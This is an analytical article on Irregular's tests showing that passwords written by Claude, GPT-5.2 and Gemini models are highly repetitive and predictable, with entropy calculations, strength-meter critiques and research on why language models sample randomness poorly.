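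### Gemini 3 Pro's warning

Irregular also tried Gemini 3 Pro, the larger model in the same family, but did not publish a list of its passwords. Its reply included a warning against using the password it had generated. According to TechRadar, the warning applied to sensitive accounts and recommended passphrases and a password manager. Gemini 3 Flash gave no such warning in Irregular's tests.

The reason given in Gemini 3 Pro's warning was that the password is "processed through servers". Irregular considers this misleading because it leaves out the main problem, which is that the password is easier to guess than it looks. Someone who trusts Google with their data could reasonably conclude that the password is safe to use. Someone else might switch to a language model on their own computer, which would keep the password off Google's servers but not make it more random.

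The warning describes a real risk. GitGuardian's *The Bot Fingerprint* points out that a password from an AI service passes over the network, becomes known to the provider and may end up in a log file on the user's machine. It counts this as a leak, separate from the password's predictability. Gemini 3 Pro's advice was partly better than its reasoning, since a password manager avoids both the leak and the predictability. A passphrase does so only if the user picks the words with dice or a secure random generator, and a user who asked the chatbot for one would be relying on the same model again.

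### Passwords on sticky notes

Irregular's test of the image generator Nano Banana Pro was much less systematic. The researchers used Gemini 3 in its "Thinking" mode and asked for a picture of a post-it note on a monitor with "a secure password written on it". The pictures were strongly biased toward a password from a well-known xkcd comic about password strength. Irregular calls it the "easy" one, presumably `correct horse battery staple`, which the comic presents as easy to remember.

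The comic's method is sound because four words chosen at random can be both memorable and hard to guess. But this phrase is so famous that any competent attacker would try it early. Irregular suggests the model may associate passwords on sticky notes with poor security. Another possible explanation is the phrase's fame, since it would appear many times in training material from the internet.

When the researchers instead asked Nano Banana Pro to choose a random password and write it on a note, the pictures usually contained passwords with the familiar Gemini patterns. This is not very surprising, because Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists the generator as Gemini 3 Pro Image, a member of the same family. Irregular shows examples but does not report how many pictures it generated, so readers can't tell how often each password appears.

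### The three batches compared

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct passwords out of 50 | 30 | 49 | 50 |
| Copies of the most common password | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Most common first character | `G` (26) | `v` (44) | `k` (21) |
| Most common eight-character opening | `G7$kL9#m` (26) | `vQ7!mZ2#` (18) | `kP9#vR2!` (4) |
| Longest opening shared by two distinct passwords | 14 characters | 19 characters | 15 characters |
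| Different characters used | 33 | 48 | 40 |
| Most common length (range) | 16 (14–16) | 20 (16–24) | 16 (14–18) |

The models rank differently depending on the measure. Claude has by far the most duplicates, but GPT-5.2 has the most predictable first character. Gemini has no duplicates and the least repetitive openings, yet it uses fewer different characters than GPT-5.2. A secure random generator drawing from 70 characters would almost certainly use all 70 in a batch of any of these sizes.

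The three lists also share several features, even though the models come from different companies. The digit 2 appears in all 150 passwords, `#` is missing from only two, and zero never appears. Only one of the 2,554 characters is a vowel, the `u` in Gemini's `K#7v!mP92$zQ&u6L`. If the models had picked evenly from the 70-character set, about 365 would be vowels.

Repeated characters are almost as rare. None of Claude's or GPT-5.2's passwords contains the same character twice, and only one of Gemini's does, `k9#vL2!mP9R&zQ5*`, which has two 9s. The lack of repeats is more striking for GPT-5.2 than for Claude because GPT-5.2's passwords are longer. A random 20-character password would avoid repeats only about 5% of the time, compared with 16% for a 16-character one.

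### Why duplicates and patterns are separate faults

A program can avoid duplicates and still produce passwords that are easy to guess. If it always printed the same 14 characters followed by a two-digit serial number, the first hundred users would get distinct passwords, but an attacker who knew the pattern could guess any of them in at most a hundred tries. A program can also produce duplicates with no visible pattern. If it picked at random from a list of 30 passwords made by a secure random generator, users would often get the same one, and anyone who obtained the list could try all 30.

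A lack of duplicates in 50 runs is weak evidence that passwords are hard to guess. A generator that chose evenly among only 10,000 possible passwords would produce 50 distinct ones about 88% of the time. An attacker with a stolen database and a fast hash function could try all 10,000 in far less than a second. Gemini's number of possible passwords may be much larger, but the absence of duplicates in its runs doesn't show that it is.

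The patterns are much stronger evidence. The chance that any two of 50 random passwords share their first eight characters is about 1 in 470 billion. Four of Gemini's passwords start with `kP9#vR2!`, so the batch is clearly not random even without a duplicate.

The two faults also help attackers in different situations. Duplicates matter most when a login page allows only a few attempts, because the attacker can start with the most common password. That guess would be right 36% of the time for Claude's batch and 4% for GPT-5.2's, though the GPT-5.2 figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single matching pair. Patterns matter more in offline guessing, where the attacker can test millions of variations on `vQ7!mZ2#` or `kP9#v`.

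Users are also more likely to notice duplicates than similar passwords. Someone who asks Claude for a password on two different days may see the same string twice and become suspicious. GPT-5.2 and Gemini would usually give two different strings, and the user could easily miss the resemblance if the first password is hidden in a browser's saved logins.

### Limits of the comparison

The gap between Claude and the other two models is too large to be due to chance in 50 runs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini differ by only one matching pair, so another 50 runs could easily reverse their order.

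The models may also have differed in whether they reasoned before answering. Gemini 3 models do, with reasoning set to high by default. GPT-5.2 probably did not. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* says the model accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning is off, which is the default, and Irregular set the temperature to 0.7. Claude probably did not reason either, since AWS's *Extended thinking* says Claude's reasoning mode on Bedrock is incompatible with changes to the temperature.

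Reasoning could reduce duplicates without making a model better at choosing characters, because the reasoning text would vary from run to run and change the probabilities of the characters that follow. Irregular does not report which reasoning level it used for Gemini 3 Flash, so the absence of duplicates might come from this setting rather than the model.

Even using the same temperature did not make the test conditions equal. Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex reasoning. Nothing in the published list looks like a malfunction, but a developer who followed Google's advice would use a higher temperature than the test did, which normally produces more variety.

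Irregular sensibly counted only the first password in each GPT-5.2 reply, because the later passwords in a reply are not independent of the first. But a person who receives five suggestions may well pick the third. Irregular did not publish the other 85 passwords, so readers of its article cannot check whether they contain more duplicates or follow the same patterns as the first passwords.

The results also come from a single short prompt. Asking for a password of a certain length, or for a particular website, might change how often each pattern appears. A different version of the model might also change this, such as gpt-5.2-chat-latest, which OpenAI offers developers for behavior closer to ChatGPT's.

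GitGuardian's later sample of 200 passwords from GPT-5.2 suggests that such differences can be large. `7!` appeared in 52% of its passwords, compared with 90% of Irregular's, and `vQ7!mZ` appeared in 6%, compared with 42%. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, but their cause is unclear because GitGuardian does not give its prompt or temperature.

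## How many guesses the passwords would take

Strength meters rated the passwords very highly. When Irregular entered one of Claude's passwords into several meters, KeePass and others put it at around 100 bits, and zxcvbn estimated that cracking it would take "centuries". Manthorpe reports an estimate of 129 million trillion years from another checker.

Irregular estimates about 27 bits of entropy for Claude's passwords and about 20 bits for a password from GPT-5.2. These estimates would correspond to 2²⁷ (134 million) and 2²⁰ (about a million) possible passwords if all were equally likely. They are far from equally likely, since a single password makes up 36% of the Claude batch.

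### How KeePass arrives at 100 bits

KeePass's strength meter calculates scores such as 100 bits using the code in *QualityEstimation.cs*. For a jumbled string, it adds one amount for the order of the character types (capitals, lowercase letters, digits and symbols) and another for the choice of character within each type.

Claude's most common password, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, has four uppercase letters, four lowercase letters, four digits and four symbols. KeePass therefore counts 2 bits per position for an even choice among four types, or 32 bits for all 16 positions. It then adds 4.70 bits for each letter (one of 26), 3.32 for each digit (one of 10) and 5.04 for each symbol (one of 33, including the space). These add about 71 bits, for a total of about 103.

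The password should not get 32 bits for the order of its character types, because it repeats the sequence capital, digit, symbol, lowercase letter four times. KeePass doesn't detect this pattern because it only counts how many characters of each type there are. It does search for popular passwords, repeated sections, long numbers and evenly spaced sequences such as `abc`, but not for a repeating order of character types.

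Claude's habits raise the score this formula gives its password, which has a perfectly even mix of character types and no repeats. A 16-character password from a secure random generator that uses Irregular's 70 characters would usually score several bits lower. It would normally contain more letters than digits or symbols, which lowers the first amount, and repeat at least one character, which lowers the second.

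A high score can therefore be a poor reason to choose one password over another. In *Password Quality on Preview tab*, a KeePass feature request, Pandit (2016) admitted to generating passwords until one had the highest possible score. The user wellread1 replied that this only shrinks the pool of possible passwords, and that an attacker could apply the same filter. He suggested calculating strength from how the password was made, counting only the truly random parts.

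The website of *vibetell*, a later tool for recognizing passwords written by language models, has an example password that begins with all 16 characters of Claude's most common password and adds four more. A simplified version of KeePass's formula rates it at 128.5 bits, and zxcvbn gives it the top score. The site's own rough estimate is 105 bits at first, 92 after allowing for the rotation of character types, and 73 after also allowing for the models' favourite characters. According to the site, the password is even less secure in reality. Searching 73 bits would still take far too many guesses, so character types and favourite characters account for only part of the weakness.

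### Claude's 27 bits

Irregular estimated the entropy of Claude's passwords by counting how often each character appeared at each position in the 50 passwords it published. Seven different characters appear in the first position, and each adds −p log₂(p) bits to the estimate, where p is the fraction of the passwords that start with it.

| First character | Share | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|
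| `G` | 52% | 0.49 |
| `k` | 18% | 0.45 |
| `g` | 14% | 0.40 |
| `x`, `T`, `j` and `K` | 4% each | 0.74 together |
| Total | 100% | 2.08 |

A character chosen at random from 70 equally likely options would have 6.13 bits of entropy. Gizmodo applied 2.08 bits to every character, which would give a 16-character password 33 bits, but entropy varies considerably by position. Repeating the calculation for each position gives the following results. The last two rows cover only the passwords that are long enough, 45 for position 15 and 33 for position 16.

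| Position | Most common character | Share | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `G` | 52% | 2.08 |
| 2 | `7` | 92% | 0.48 |
| 3 | `$` | 66% | 1.10 |
| 4 | `k` | 60% | 1.61 |
| 5 | `L` | 60% | 1.34 |
| 6 | `9` | 92% | 0.48 |
| 7 | `#` | 62% | 1.32 |
| 8 | `m` | 60% | 2.02 |
| 9 | `Q` | 70% | 1.51 |
| 10 | `2` | 76% | 1.43 |
| 11 | `&` | 50% | 2.10 |
| 12 | `x` | 54% | 2.39 |
| 13 | `P` | 44% | 2.85 |
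| 14 | `4` | 60% | 2.39 |
| 15 | `!` | 60% | 2.28 |
| 16 | `w` | 61% | 2.04 |

The total is 27.4 bits, which agrees with Irregular's figure of 27. The figure for a random password is 98 bits. The second column, read from top to bottom, spells out the most common password.

Most of the drop comes from looking at each position separately. The batch contains 33 different characters, so a count that ignored position could give at most log₂(33) = 5.04 bits per character, or about 81 bits for the whole password. Claude's passwords are much more predictable than that because the same characters keep appearing in the same places.

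Adding up the positions is correct only if the characters are independent, and in this list they are not. If they were, multiplying the shares in the table shows that the most common password would appear about once in 1,900 runs, but it appeared in 18 of 50.

The entropies of positions 1 to 8, the first half of the password, add up to 10.4 bits. This sum overstates the entropy because the characters are not independent. For example, every password that starts with `G` continues with `7$kL9#m`, so the seven characters after the `G` add no entropy. The batch has 13 different eight-character openings, and the entropy of these openings as whole units is only 2.6 bits.

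Links between characters can only lower the total, so 27 bits is roughly a ceiling. A small sample misses rare characters, which makes each position look slightly more predictable than it is. A standard correction for this adds about 1.5 bits, and counting the variation in length adds another half a bit, but the ceiling stays below 30 bits.

Irregular mentions a better method, finding the probability of each character given all the characters before it. Fifty passwords are too few for this because, after the first few characters, most beginnings in the list match only one password, either the most common one or another. That leaves almost no variation in the next character to count.

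The article gives no total for Gemini 3 Flash. The first character of Gemini's passwords has an entropy of 1.90 bits, slightly less than for Claude's. For GPT-5.2's passwords, it is only 0.61 bits, because 44 of the 50 start with `v`.

### GPT-5.2's 20 bits

Irregular could read some of GPT-5.2's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from a list, because OpenAI's API can return the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step. Claude's API doesn't offer this option. Raising e to the power of a log-probability gives the probability, so a value of −0.77 means about 46.3%.

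The researchers sent the usual prompt and examined the first password in the reply, `V7m#Qp4!zL9@tR2^xN6$`. The most likely token for the first character was `v`, with a probability of 46.3%. The model produced `V`, which was tied with `m` for second place. The five most likely tokens had a combined probability of 81.3%. Irregular treated the remaining 18.7% as a single sixth token, which gives an entropy of 2.19 bits for this character.

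The first character was the least predictable of the 20. Most of the others had less than 1 bit of entropy each, which makes them easier to guess than a coin flip. The whole password had about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for 20 random characters.

One of the published figures contains a small error. Irregular gives the 15th character, a `2`, a probability of 99.7% and an entropy of 0.004 bits. A probability of 99.7% would mean about 0.03 bits:

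- The likely character contributes −0.997 × log₂(0.997) ≈ 0.004 bits.
- The remaining 0.3%, treated as one token, contributes −0.003 × log₂(0.003) ≈ 0.025 bits.

Either the researchers left out the second term or the probability was really 99.97%, which gives 0.004 bits. A misprint seems more likely because their calculation for the first character includes every term. The difference is too small to affect the total of 20 bits.

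Grouping the less likely tokens together makes the estimate somewhat too low. If the 18.7% at the first position were spread evenly over the other 65 characters, the total would be 3.3 bits instead of 2.19. The effect is much smaller at positions where one character is almost certain.

This method improves on the one for Claude because each probability already takes the preceding characters into account, so the links between characters do not inflate the total. Averaging the results over many replies would have approached the true entropy of the model's passwords. But the researchers published the calculation for only one reply, and others could give quite different totals.

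The reply Irregular chose was also unusual because it starts with `V`, as only one of the 50 passwords in the GPT-5.2 list does. The 46% probability for `v` doesn't match the list either, since `v` came first in 44 of 50 runs, which would almost never happen at that probability.

Temperature probably explains part of this gap. The researchers collected the list at a temperature of 0.7. If the log-probabilities describe the model at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.7 would raise the chance of `v` from 46% to about 70%, still well short of 88%. The rest of the gap may come from the words before the password. The reply opened with a sentence introducing several "strong password options", and a different opening would change the first character's probabilities.

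Twenty bits is therefore a reasonable indication of how predictable GPT-5.2's passwords are, but not a measurement of the model as a whole. The figure would probably be lower at the temperature Irregular used for its lists.

### Why an average misleads

Claude's batch of 50 passwords contains 156 matching pairs. If Claude chose evenly from a list of 134 million passwords, the size that 27 bits corresponds to, the chance of even one matching pair in the batch would be about 1 in 110,000. The 27-bit figure therefore doesn't mean that an attacker would have to work through 134 million passwords.

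The same test applies to GPT-5.2, although its batch has only one matching pair. If the model chose evenly among a million passwords, about one batch in 860 would contain a duplicate. Some of GPT-5.2's passwords are therefore probably much more common than one in a million, though Irregular may have found the duplicate by chance.

Entropy is an average over everything a generator might produce, and a large number of rare passwords can keep it high even when one password is very common. Suppose a program gives the same fixed password 36% of the time and otherwise uses a secure random generator to make 98-bit passwords. Its entropy would be about 64 bits, which sounds safe, but an attacker could guess the passwords of more than a third of its users on the first try.

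Bonneau had already argued in *The science of guessing* that Shannon's entropy is the wrong measure of how hard passwords are to guess. Entropy describes the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a password if each question can cover any group of passwords at once, such as "Is it one of these million?", but an attacker has to try passwords one at a time. Bonneau analysed the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users, which he collected over 48 hours in May 2011 in a scrambled form that showed only how often each one occurred.

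The average number of guesses can be just as misleading, because real attackers give up on the hardest accounts and take the easy ones. Bonneau's example is the 2009 leak of 32 million passwords from the gaming website RockYou. More than twenty users seem to have used random 128-bit strings as passwords. Those accounts alone push the average number of guesses above 2¹⁰⁶, even though many other passwords were easy to guess.

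Bonneau therefore recommends measures that reflect what an attacker can achieve with a limited number of guesses. The simplest is min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the likeliest password:

H∞ = −log₂(p₁)

For the Claude batch, p₁ is 0.36, so the min-entropy is 1.47 bits. Among the Yahoo users, 1.08% shared the most common password, which gives 6.53 bits. One guess at a password from the Claude batch is therefore about 33 times as likely to succeed as one guess at a Yahoo user's password.

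Another advantage of min-entropy is that a small sample can estimate it fairly well. By Bonneau's rule of thumb, the relative error in a password's share is about one divided by the square root of the number of times it appears, or about 24% for 18 appearances. The wider range of 24% to 50% for the true share gives a min-entropy between 1.0 and 2.1 bits. GPT-5.2's most common password appeared only twice, so its estimate of 4.6 bits is very unreliable. Gemini's list has no duplicates, so it gives no useful estimate.

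A sample of 50 is much less informative about the entropy of whole passwords, which was 4.0 bits in the Claude batch. Even 50 different passwords, which a secure random generator would produce, would give only log₂(50) = 5.64 bits, the maximum for a batch of this size. The 4.0-bit estimate is therefore almost certainly too low, and the true figure lies between 4 and just under 30 bits.

Larger samples do not easily solve this problem. Even after almost 70 million users in Bonneau's data, the next user would have had a 42.5% chance of having a password not yet seen. His entropy estimates were still rising, while his min-entropy estimates had stabilized early.

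These measures also answer different questions about Claude:

| Measure | Result for the Claude batch | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over positions | 27.4 bits | A rough upper limit on the average unpredictability |
| Entropy of whole passwords | 4.0 bits | The variety within these 50 passwords, too low for the model itself |
| Min-entropy | 1.47 bits | The chance that the best single guess succeeds |

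Finding half of Claude's passwords also takes far fewer guesses than 27 bits would imply. If the model chose evenly among 134 million passwords, which is equivalent to 27 bits, finding half would take 67 million guesses. But the estimated chance of a new password on the next run is 52%, so the 30 distinct passwords in the batch probably account for about 48% of what the model would produce under the same conditions. A few dozen guesses may therefore be enough to find half of its passwords.

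The other half could be much harder to guess. A rare password, such as `x7$Km9#pL2@qW4!z`, might take thousands or millions of guesses, but the batch is too small to tell which. Users could not tell whether they had received a rare password, because the rare ones look just like the common one.

All these figures apply only if the attacker knows or suspects where the password came from. A tiny share of all the accounts on a website would have Claude's most common password. Bonneau's 1.08%, by contrast, is a share of all the Yahoo users he observed.

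### From guesses to time

Irregular writes that a million guesses could take seconds, and that a password with 27 bits of entropy would take seconds to crack on a standard computer instead of billions of years on a supercomputer. According to a footnote, these times assume that the attacker has stolen a password hash made with a fast algorithm and can make unlimited guesses. Lahav's remark to Manthorpe that "even old computers can crack them" presumably depends on the same assumptions.

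The time needed varies enormously with the assumptions. Wheeler's zxcvbn estimates times for four situations, each with a rough guessing rate. The table applies those rates to Irregular's two estimates, again as if every candidate were equally likely. It shows the time to try every candidate, and finding the password would take half as long on average.

| Situation | Guesses per second or hour | 2²⁰ guesses | 2²⁷ guesses |
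|---|---|---|---|
| Login page that limits attempts | 100 an hour | 1.2 years | 153 years |
| Login page without a limit | 10 a second | 29 hours | 155 days |
| Stolen hash, slow hash function | 10,000 a second | 105 seconds | 3.7 hours |
| Stolen hash, fast hash function | 10 billion a second | 0.0001 seconds | 0.013 seconds |

The table's rate for fast hash functions is conservative. Wheeler considers anything from one billion to one trillion guesses a second reasonable, and the single graphics card in Kaspersky's example is about 16 times as fast as the table's rate. The rate for slow hash functions assumes several attackers and a moderately slow function, so passwords would take longer to guess if a website chose a slower one.

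A slow hash function makes each guess in this table take a million times as long, but guessing a 27-bit password would still take only a few hours, up from a fraction of a second. The choice of hash hardly matters for a truly random 98-bit password, because guessing it would take about a trillion years even with the fast hash.

Limits on login attempts protect much better against a long search. At 100 guesses an hour, an attacker would need more than a year to try a million candidates on one account, and many websites would lock the account long before then. Bonneau found no standard limit, but he cites recommendations of 3 and 10 attempts.

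Neither defence helps much if someone's password is `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` and the attacker tries that string first.

The program zxcvbn scores passwords from 0 to 4 based on how many guesses they should take, with 4 for at least 10 billion. A password that took 134 million guesses would score 3, which Wheeler describes as moderate protection if a slow hash is stolen. One that took a million would score 2, enough only against guessing through a login page. Claude's most common password would score 0 if it were at the top of the program's list of common passwords.

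## Why the models repeat themselves, and what changes it

Opus 4.6 gave Irregular the password `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` in all ten runs at temperature 0.0, the lowest Claude accepts. The same password appeared in 18 of 50 runs in the main batch, at 0.7, and in two of ten runs at 1.0, the highest Claude accepts.

The result at temperature 0.0 is expected, because the software then always picks the most likely token. The most common password in the main batch is therefore the one Claude produces when every token is the most likely one. Providers' systems usually keep a little randomness even at 0.0, but none appeared in ten runs.

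The result at temperature 1.0 is harder to interpret. Raising the temperature from 0.7 may have made the password much rarer or hardly changed its share, since a model that still gave it 36% of the time would produce it at most twice in about a quarter of ten-run batches.

### Why raising the temperature is not enough

To write the same 16-character password in 36% of runs, a model must assign a very high probability to almost every character in it. Each character needs a probability of about 94% on average, given the characters before it.

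A temperature of T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. Suppose one character has a probability of 99.7% and another has the remaining 0.3%, a ratio of 332 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the ratio falls to 18 to 1, which still gives the more likely character a probability of 95%. Reducing the ratio to 2 to 1 would require a temperature above 8.

Claude's limit of 1.0 is stricter still. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as the model computed them, and lower settings make them more uneven, so developers can't use temperature to make Claude's choices more even.

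Jang and colleagues measured a more extreme case in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. Its log-probabilities made A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Turning that ratio into 70 to 30 would take a temperature of ln(2,500,000) / ln(70/30), or about 17, but the API allows at most 2. Without any instruction about percentages, A was only about 665 times as likely as B, so asking for a mixture had shifted the probabilities further toward A.

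People who run an open model on their own computers can set the temperature as high as they like. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3 models for random numbers at temperatures up to 10. The results moved closer to the requested distribution as the temperature rose, but never passed a statistical test. Above 2, the models also often failed to put the number where the researchers had asked, and gave more numbers of absurd size.

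### Random choices in other tasks

Language models have the same difficulty with random choices much simpler than passwords. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for numbers from 15 probability distributions, ranging from an even spread between 0 and 1 to distributions with occasional extreme values. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout.

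Each model produced 1,000 numbers per distribution in two ways, once all in one reply and once through 1,000 separate requests. With separate requests, which is how Irregular collected its passwords, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical test on all 15 distributions. With a single reply, the best model passed on six distributions and the median model passed on one.

With a sample of 1,000, even a slightly uneven source would fail this test, so the failures alone don't show how large the biases are. Other experiments show that many of them are very large. Jang and colleagues asked each of six models 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, at a temperature of 1.

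| Model | Favourite number | Share of answers | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |

Gemini 3 Flash gave the number 42 in 91% of its answers here, yet never repeated a password in Irregular's 50 runs. Both can be true because a password involves many more choices than a number. If a model picked its most likely character 90% of the time at each of 16 steps, it would produce its most likely password only 19% of the time. At 70% per step, that falls to about once in 300 runs.

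When the researchers told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it complied, but gave 37 in 52% of its answers. Banning 7 from the numbers 1 to 10 made 3 the most common answer, at 71%. In the alphabet test, GPT-4o had chosen G 47% of the time. Banning G spread the answers much more widely, and the most common, K, made up only 16%. These results suggest that a model told to avoid its usual password would often repeat a different one.

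Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, showed how an attacker could exploit such habits. They told Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker could not predict the choice. An attacker would escape a perfectly random patrol 75% of the time, even after watching it. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3 Flash inspected one server so rarely that an attack on it would have succeeded 96.6% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figure was 99.9%. This happened even though the prompt explained why the choice needed to be random.

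### Asking for a list instead

Models choose more evenly when the prompt includes their earlier answers. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro spread its choices fairly evenly over the digits 0 to 9 when each request included all the digits it had already given. But it tended to jump away from the latest digit, so the sequence was still not random. When the researchers asked for many digits at once, the model sometimes repeated the same cycle of ten digits.

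This helps little with passwords, because two people in separate conversations don't share a history. When the researchers compared Gemini's lists with one another, the first and second values were still biased. Jang and colleagues found that the answers in GPT-4o's lists of 20 came in nearly the same order every time. Someone who asks for 20 passwords and takes the first may therefore be no safer than someone who asks for one.

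### Training data and later tuning

Part of the bias probably comes from the models' training data. Gu and colleagues suggest that models favour 7 and 42 because these numbers are common in that data, though they did not count how often the numbers appear. The wording of a request also matters. When asked to choose evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire", a model favoured "up". When the researchers listed "up" and "down" first, it favoured "left" and "right".

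The evidence about later training is better. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Gu and colleagues compared the probabilities that base and tuned models gave to each digit when asked for a random one. The base version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%. The tuned version gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. Tuning reduced the entropy of the digit from 3.27 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, to 1.46.

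Jang and colleagues found the same effect in three other model families. They asked the models for answers drawn from five distributions, including a fair coin and an uneven choice among five options, and measured what share of the answers would have to change to match the requested distribution.

| Model | Mismatch before tuning | Mismatch after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 34% |
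| Mistral 7B | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 54% |

The base models needed examples in the prompt to understand the task, which could have explained some of the gap. To rule this out, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and gave Qwen2.5's base model the changes from tuning a little at a time. The mismatch rose steadily from 20% to 46%, and to 52% when they made the changes a quarter larger than tuning had.

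They also followed OLMo 2 through its stages of tuning. The mismatch was 24% in the base model, 32% after training to imitate example answers, 41% after training on which of two answers people prefer, and 44% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. More ordinary training did not cause a similar increase. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, but not tuned to follow instructions, had a mismatch of 17%.

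A plausible reason for the repetition is that tuning usually rewards one good answer at a time. Once a model finds an answer that scores well, repeating it is the best strategy, because the score doesn't penalize giving everyone the same one. For most questions this is harmless or even desirable.

The base models also failed on the harder distributions, so tuning worsens the problem but does not create it. The comparison covers small open models choosing among a few options. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the base versions of the models in Irregular's tests, so outsiders cannot check whether tuning also made those models' passwords more repetitive.

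### Prompts that build a random string first

Irregular concludes that the weakness of passwords written by language models is "unfixable by prompting or temperature adjustments". The evidence supports this for temperature but is more mixed for prompting.

Simple corrections fail. Jang and colleagues tried seven on GPT-4o, such as telling the model about its bias, showing it 20 suitable answers, and asking it to reason step by step. The average mismatch was 52% with plain requests and between 43% and 52% with the corrections. For one correction, they told the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For a choice between two options at 70% and 30%, any number below 0.7 meant the first option. The model's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it chose the first option every time.

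The same model could describe the requested distributions with a mismatch of only 3%, but it had no way to draw from them. Describing the distribution doesn't help with passwords, because the right one is already known (every character equally likely) and the hard part is drawing from it.

A more successful method is to have the model write a random string and calculate its choice from that. Misaki and Akiba, of the Japanese company Sakana AI, tested this in *String Seed of Thought* (2025). The models often added up the characters' numerical codes and took the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For example, the codes of `K7mP` are 75, 55, 109 and 80, which add up to 319. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, which could stand for "paper" in a choice between rock, paper and scissors.

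The calculation helps because it uses every character. Even if each one is somewhat predictable, their sum is less so. Misaki and Akiba prove that, if the characters are independent and most are not strongly biased, the result approaches an even choice as the string gets longer. They tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B in ten sets of 100 trials for each task. On a measure where zero is a perfect match, GPT-4o's score for rock, paper and scissors improved from 0.061 to 0.007. An ordinary random number generator scored 0.003. DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched the generator even with 64 options.

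Choosing among 64 options takes only 6 bits of randomness, though, and a 16-character password should have 98. The tests therefore could not have shown whether a model had enough randomness for a password. A model that always picked one of the same 10,000 strings could still appear to choose evenly among 64 words, but an attacker would need at most 10,000 guesses to find a password calculated from one of those strings.

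Applying a fixed rule to the string a model writes cannot remove the repetition, because the same string always produces the same password. If a model writes one string in 5% of its runs, at least 5% of its runs will end in the same password, however thoroughly the rule scrambles the characters.

The strings are far from random. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six models for 1,000 random strings each, all 16 characters long and drawn from the 95 characters that a standard keyboard can type. Claude Opus 4.6 used only 68 of those characters and Kimi K2.5 only 29. Even the two models that used nearly all of them used some more often than others. When the researchers tried the method from Sakana AI on Qwen3.5-27B, many of its strings began with `K7mP9xQ2`. The first five characters match `K7#mP9`,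 the opening that Irregular found in passwords from Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, except for the missing `#`.

### Comparing two strings

Guo and colleagues tried to cancel out these biases by having the model write two strings. The model shuffles each string, then compares the two one position at a time, writing 1 if the character in the first string has the higher code and 0 otherwise. It does this for 16 positions and converts the resulting binary digits into a number between 0 and 1.

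If both characters come independently from the same uneven distribution, each is equally likely to be the higher one, so the bias largely disappears. Some bias remains because ties always count as 0. If the two characters match 10% of the time, the digit will be 1 in only 45% of cases. The two strings are also not independent, because the model generates the second with the first already in its context.

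The method produced the most accurate distribution in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. Claude Opus 4.6 improved greatly but remained clearly biased. For numbers meant to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, its largest deviation from the correct cumulative share fell from 72 percentage points with a plain request to 24 with one string and 14 with two. An ideal source would usually stay below 10 in a sample of that size.

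Sixteen binary digits allow only 65,536 results, and the graphics card that makes 164 billion guesses a second could try them all in less than a millionth of a second. A 98-bit password would need at least seven of these 16-digit binary numbers, even if every digit were perfectly random. Guo and colleagues warn against using their method for security because an attacker who knows the prompt may be able to predict the strings.

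Neither group tested passwords, but a prompt of this kind would probably reduce duplicates, so Irregular's "unfixable" is too strong if it refers only to repetition. The claim has held up so far for password-grade randomness. A long enough string might in principle contain 98 bits, but Claude's 16-character passwords have a min-entropy of about 1.5 bits, and at that rate the string would need more than 1,000 characters. The model would then have to do a long calculation without mistakes, and the user could not check how random the string had been.

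Gu and colleagues' results suggest that a model can follow a procedure for generating random digits but needs the randomness to come from outside. Given a program for generating the digits and a starting number, called a seed, Qwen3-8B worked out the right digit 97.5% of the time without running the program. When models had to choose the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds and the bias returned. A model that can run commands can get outside randomness directly.

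### Which coding agents call a generator

Irregular also tested coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI. These agents can create a secure password with a single command, such as `openssl rand`, which returns output from a secure random generator.

| Agent | Model | "Please generate a password" | "Please suggest a password" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | Usually made one up | Not reported |
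| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | Usually called a secure generator | Made one up |
| Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | Made one up in several examples | Not reported |
| Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Sometimes called a secure generator, sometimes made one up | Not reported |
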